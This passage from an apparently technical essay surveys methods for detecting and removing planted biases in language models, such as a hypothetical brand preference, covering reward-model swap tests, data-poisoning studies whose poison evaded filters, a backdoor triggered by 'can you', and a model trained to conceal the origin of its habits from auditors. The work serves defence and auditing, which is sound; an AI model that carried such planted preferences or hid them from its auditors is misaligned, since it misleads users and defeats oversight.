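The equivalent test for a political slant is to compare the scores a reward model gives to matching statements from the left and right, as *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* did. That paper also shows why testing the reward model is safer than inspecting its training data. Reward models trained on truthfulness datasets usually leaned left even after the researchers removed explicitly political content, and the researchers could not explain why.

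Swapping a detail in the user's prompt can also reveal whether a reward model favors answers tailored to the user. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test in which a reward model scored identical responses under prompts that differed only in race or gender. The reward model gave higher scores under the white and male prompts. This constant preference has no effect on GRPO, which compares only responses to the same prompt. But each response also scored higher under the prompt it was written for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, which would teach a model to tailor its answers. A similar test that swaps the party a user supports could catch a reward model that favors warmth toward each user's own party, a bias that would cancel out in an average over all users.

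The format of a test can change its result. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), five reward models scored between 0.42 and 0.59 on a set of moral judgments when every item used the same yes-or-no question, and between 0.69 and 0.79 when the instruction matched the task. A swap test should therefore use the same chat format as the training it is meant to predict.

A developer can look for warning signs even earlier, in the preference data, before anyone trains a reward model. Shapira and colleagues define a statistic for pairs in which only one response shows the habit. It is the average score difference that would explain the raters' choices, and it is positive when an ideally fitted reward would favor the habit. If Orvane answers won 52.5% of such pairs, the statistic would be about 0.10, and a developer would need about 3,100 of these pairs to distinguish that win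 rate from an even split. Parikh found almost no such pairs in Olmo 3's preference data, so a developer would probably have to commission new comparisons for each product.

### Searching without a suspect

Some recent methods look for biases without specifying them in advance. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for features that predict which response people preferred in RewardBench2, a collection of preference judgments. The search found known patterns involving length and formatting. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal had an odds ratio of 161 for being the preferred response. A brand that appears in a few printer answers and wins 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to odds of only about 1.1, would be much harder to find.

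*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search based on one reward model's choices. The researchers took 50 pairs of responses and generated possible reasons why the model scored one above the other. They kept a reason if adding or removing the feature it named changed the scores as expected and if the model's choice conflicted with a clear human preference.

Both requirements make a planted brand preference easy to miss. Fifty pairs on general subjects may not include a question about printers. The method also drops pairs that people rated as ties, and a habit that raters don't care about is most likely to decide those pairs.

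### Repairing a model whose better answers carry the habit

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee tried to detect and repair the "AI" habit in *Alignment Tampering*. Their detection test relied on the model writing two distinct kinds of reply. For each of 200 prompts, they sampled 512 replies and split them at the median score. They then used the model's internal representations of half the replies to find the direction that best separated high scores from low ones, and checked whether the remaining replies formed two clusters along it.

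The test flagged 50 of the 200 prompts for the tampered model and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", the actual trigger, so the test gave a useful lead. But it was poor at identifying individual triggered prompts, with a false positive rate of 56%. It would probably do worse on a neutral Orvane habit, because dividing answers by score doesn't separate those with the brand from those without it if both score the same.

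The researchers then collected preferences repeatedly. In each round, they took the best model so far, had GPT-4.1 rank its replies to 2,560 new prompts, added the results to the old comparisons and trained a new reward model. They then restarted training from the original tampered model. The habit spread as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. But the quality of the replies also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

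The habit weakened because it had become universal in the models that supplied the new replies. When both replies in a pair contain "AI", the comparison can't favor the word, so repeated collection diluted the evidence for the habit without adding any against it. If all the new pairs had been like this, the share of all pairs in which only the chosen reply had the word would have fallen from 41% to about 14% by the fifth round.

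Three kinds of reward model designed to resist misleading features also failed to solve the problem. The table shows the results of training the tampered model with each. The habit started at 19%, and a win rate of 50% means no improvement over the original replies.

| Reward model | Method | Highest rate of the habit | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | Averages the weights of several reward models | 100% | Above 90% |
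| RRM | Adds training pairs meant to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | Restricts the information that can influence the score | 59% | 64% |

The two methods that limited the habit also limited quality. All three reward models still scored replies with the habit higher than replies without it, and best-of-N sampling increased the habit about equally with each one.

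This trade-off partly results from how the researchers built the model. Its replies without "AI" were mostly harmful, so a reward model could hardly score good replies higher without also rewarding the word. Fine-tuning the model on good replies that don't contain the word would address the cause, since the habit stopped growing in the version whose replies were equally good with or without it. For Orvane, the developer would rewrite the model's best Orvane answers to recommend other suitable printers just as helpfully. Quality should drop only slightly if the model already writes decent answers about rivals, but the developer again has to know which brand to replace.

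### Correcting a reward model that has a known bias

The methods published in 2026 for editing a reward model take little compute, but most need a list of biases to correct. Shinoda and colleagues identified the neurons whose activity tracked five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the question. They then held those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at typical values. Accuracy on the hard questions in RM-Bench, where the better answer has the plainer style, rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the other.

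A stronger correction can replace a bias with its opposite. Shinoda and colleagues also tested an earlier method that estimates the effect of length and subtracts it. This method raised the second model's accuracy on the hard questions to 80.1%, but lowered its accuracy on the easy ones, where the better answer has the richer style, from 88.4% to 59.6%.

Liu and colleagues edit only the last step of a reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of internal features, r = w·h + b. They find a direction C along which the features h vary with an attribute such as confidence, then change the weights to

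w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

At λ = 1, moving along C no longer changes the score. The method learns each direction from measured differences between responses and from deliberate rewrites, so someone has to name the attribute first. It then chooses which corrections to apply to a new dataset without human labels.

Across five reward models, combining several such edits raised accuracy on three tests of bias by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. A hundred unlabeled examples were enough to choose the same edits as the full dataset in 89% of trials, and 200 were enough in 97%. When Liu and colleagues trained two small models with an edited reward model, sycophancy fell slightly below its starting level in both instead of rising. Answer quality was higher with the edit in one model (4.53 out of ten, compared with 4.29 without it) and almost the same in the other.

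These results, and those in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), support the reply that a known habit can be easy to remove. Fein and colleagues found that length, sycophancy and overconfidence still affected five strong reward models, and that a simple correction could reduce some biases with very little labeled data and no loss of general quality. Other biases resisted this kind of correction. Raising a rubric's penalty on a named habit is simpler still, and Gaebler and colleagues substantially reduced sycophancy that way.

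But removing a reward model's bias only makes its scores neutral toward the habit, which leaves Orvane at 20%. The formula above also can't create a penalty where there was no bias, because if w·C is zero, the edit is zero for any λ. Reducing the habit requires a separate penalty, such as the 0.16 that would return Orvane to 5% at β = 0.1.

Once the name is known, a text search could apply most of that penalty with very little computation. But a penalty of 0.5 would be too large, because it would cut the habit below 0.2% at the optimum, and the model would almost never mention Orvane even to people whom its printers suited best. The penalty should instead bring the habit down to the clean model's rate, which the developer may have to estimate from models trained on other data.

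A penalty for political slant may work even if no one knows which side the poison favors. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses 500 prompts about political sentiment, each with a matching left–right pair, and 500 about helpfulness. A judge rates the slant of each answer to the sentiment prompts from 1 to 5. A balanced answer earns a reward of 4, a mildly slanted one 2 and a strongly slanted one 1, whichever way it leans. This kind of training works against a planted slant toward either party if the judge recognizes it. Brand bias is harder to penalize this way because there are thousands of brands, and a good answer about which printer to buy often has to recommend one.

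### Filtering the training data

Removing the poison before training would avoid the need for a penalty, but a filter can miss examples that contribute to a habit without showing any sign of it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) trained models on datasets that appeared only to teach short answers but also carried a favorable sentiment toward a person, country or religion. None of the main filters flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, and they flagged clean examples at about the same rate. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 then named the target when asked about its favorites. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

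| Target | A random tenth removed | Filtered by an AI model told about the attack | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of ten points may be due to chance. Rewording reduced the effect most but did not reliably remove it. The sentiment survived 11 kinds of defense in all. Even a classifier trained on real poisoned examples stopped only one of the four attacks on a smaller model.

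The experiment has several features that limit what it implies for Orvane. Nearly all the training examples were poisoned, and the researchers did not test how later reinforcement learning would affect the sentiment. The effect also depended on the share of poisoned examples in the dataset, not their number, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered, not the share, for a triggered behavior. This may be because, under the formula for imitation training, clean examples pull a broad habit toward the rate at which they show it, but don't counteract a triggered behavior because they don't contain the trigger. Someone who plants comments on the web can't supply most of a dataset, but a contractor or a model that writes training examples for another model might be able to.

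An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025; not peer-reviewed), tested filters under more realistic constraints. It assumed that the attacker works inside the company and that the training also has a legitimate purpose, which was again to shorten answers. The defender knows that purpose but not what the attacker wants to promote. The targets were the United Kingdom and turkeys (the bird).

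No filter was consistently best. When the attacker poisoned the rewards in reinforcement learning, a filter that compared the meaning of prompts with a clean dataset caught 68% of the poisoned prompts about turkeys, with 1% false positives, but only 6% of those written to promote the United Kingdom. On poisoned supervised fine-tuning data, the filters caught between 2% and 16% of the poisoned examples, while removing a random tenth of the data would catch 10%. The attacks also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, so they were not well hidden.

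False alarms may be the greater obstacle in practice. The researchers tuned a filter that looks for unusual words so that it flagged 10% of clean examples. It then flagged 77.6% of a clean dataset of harmful requests, the kind developers use to teach refusals. Real training data combines many such specialized collections, and each would look anomalous beside the others.

The planted text about Orvane is easier to spot than the poison in *Phantom Transfer* because it names and praises the company. A filter set to remove praise for Orvane could find much of it, but without the name, the filter would have to distinguish planted praise from ordinary product reviews.

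### Auditing the finished model

Testing the finished model can reveal a habit even when the training data looks harmless, because the habit has to appear in the model's answers to affect anyone. In the same experiments on hidden sentiment, Draganov, Dur and colleagues asked the poisoned models open questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" An AI judge flagged a problem in 100% of these evaluations for a pro-Reagan model that needed no trigger, compared with 30% for a clean model. Petri, a tool in which one AI model interrogates another at length, barely distinguished the two. Direct questions were much less effective on a version that needed a trigger.

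The open sentiment was easier to find than the triggered one, which partly supports the relaxed view of visible habits. But with a 30% false alarm rate on a clean model, a suspicious answer is only a reason to investigate further. A strong sentiment that appears when a model names its favorites is also easier to find than a five-point preference among printers.

Asking a model about its own training is less dependable. For *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. The model learned matching habits, such as adding movie recommendations and needless decimal places. At first, an automated interviewer could get it to explain these habits. After further training to conceal the explanation, the model almost never gave it, even when the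 interviewer already knew it.

The habits could still be counted after concealment training. The researchers measured ten of them, each on 100 prompts where it could appear, and the training did not reduce how often the model showed them. A hundred prompts are enough to detect a conspicuous habit but not a subtle one. With 100 answers from each model, a brand's share of the answers would have to rise from 20% to about 38% to give the same 80% chance of detection.

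Another lead came from inside the model, where one feature was active in many of the places the model showed its planted habits, although the habits had little in common on the surface. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know whether this feature would have led auditors to the cause. The habits may also have shared it because the model had learned a single idea that connected them, pleasing reward models. A lone preference for Orvane has no such connection to other habits that could help auditors find it.

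Researchers can measure an audit's success only when they know what is there to find. Anthropic set up such a test by training a model with a hidden objective and having four teams investigate it without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (2026) uses 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, and an AI investigator that can use different tools. It found that a tool can produce accurate guesses about the hidden behavior without helping the investigator, which may fail to use those guesses well. A developer should therefore test the whole audit, including whoever interprets the results.

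### Planting harmless test habits

A developer could plant harmless habits in a real training run to measure how much of a habit its own training removes. Test models like those in AuditBench show what auditors can find, but they don't measure this. The developer might list 20 pairs of equivalent words, such as "sofa" and "couch", and choose ten pairs at random. It would add text favoring one word from each of those ten pairs to the pre-training data and leave the other ten pairs alone as controls. Counting the words in the model's output after each training stage would show how much of each planted preference remained, and the controls would show how much such preferences drift without planting.

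The developer could use the same run to compare penalizing a habit with ignoring it, by subtracting a small amount from the reward for some of the planted words and leaving the reward unchanged for the rest.

The company could also have auditors search for the planted habits without telling them which words it chose. If the auditors found six of ten, the true detection rate for such habits could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so a useful estimate would require more habits or repeated runs. No developer appears to have published such a test on a commercial model.

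A choice between "sofa" and "couch" may not behave like a brand preference, which is tied to facts about products and to what raters value in advice. Invented brands would be a closer match, but a model that recommends a printer nobody can buy is no longer harmless. The developer could plant a preference between two real products of equal merit in a copy it never releases, although a second full training run would cost far more than the counting. Starting the copy from a late stage of pre-training would be cheaper, but a habit planted there would have to survive less ordinary text than one that entered at the beginning.
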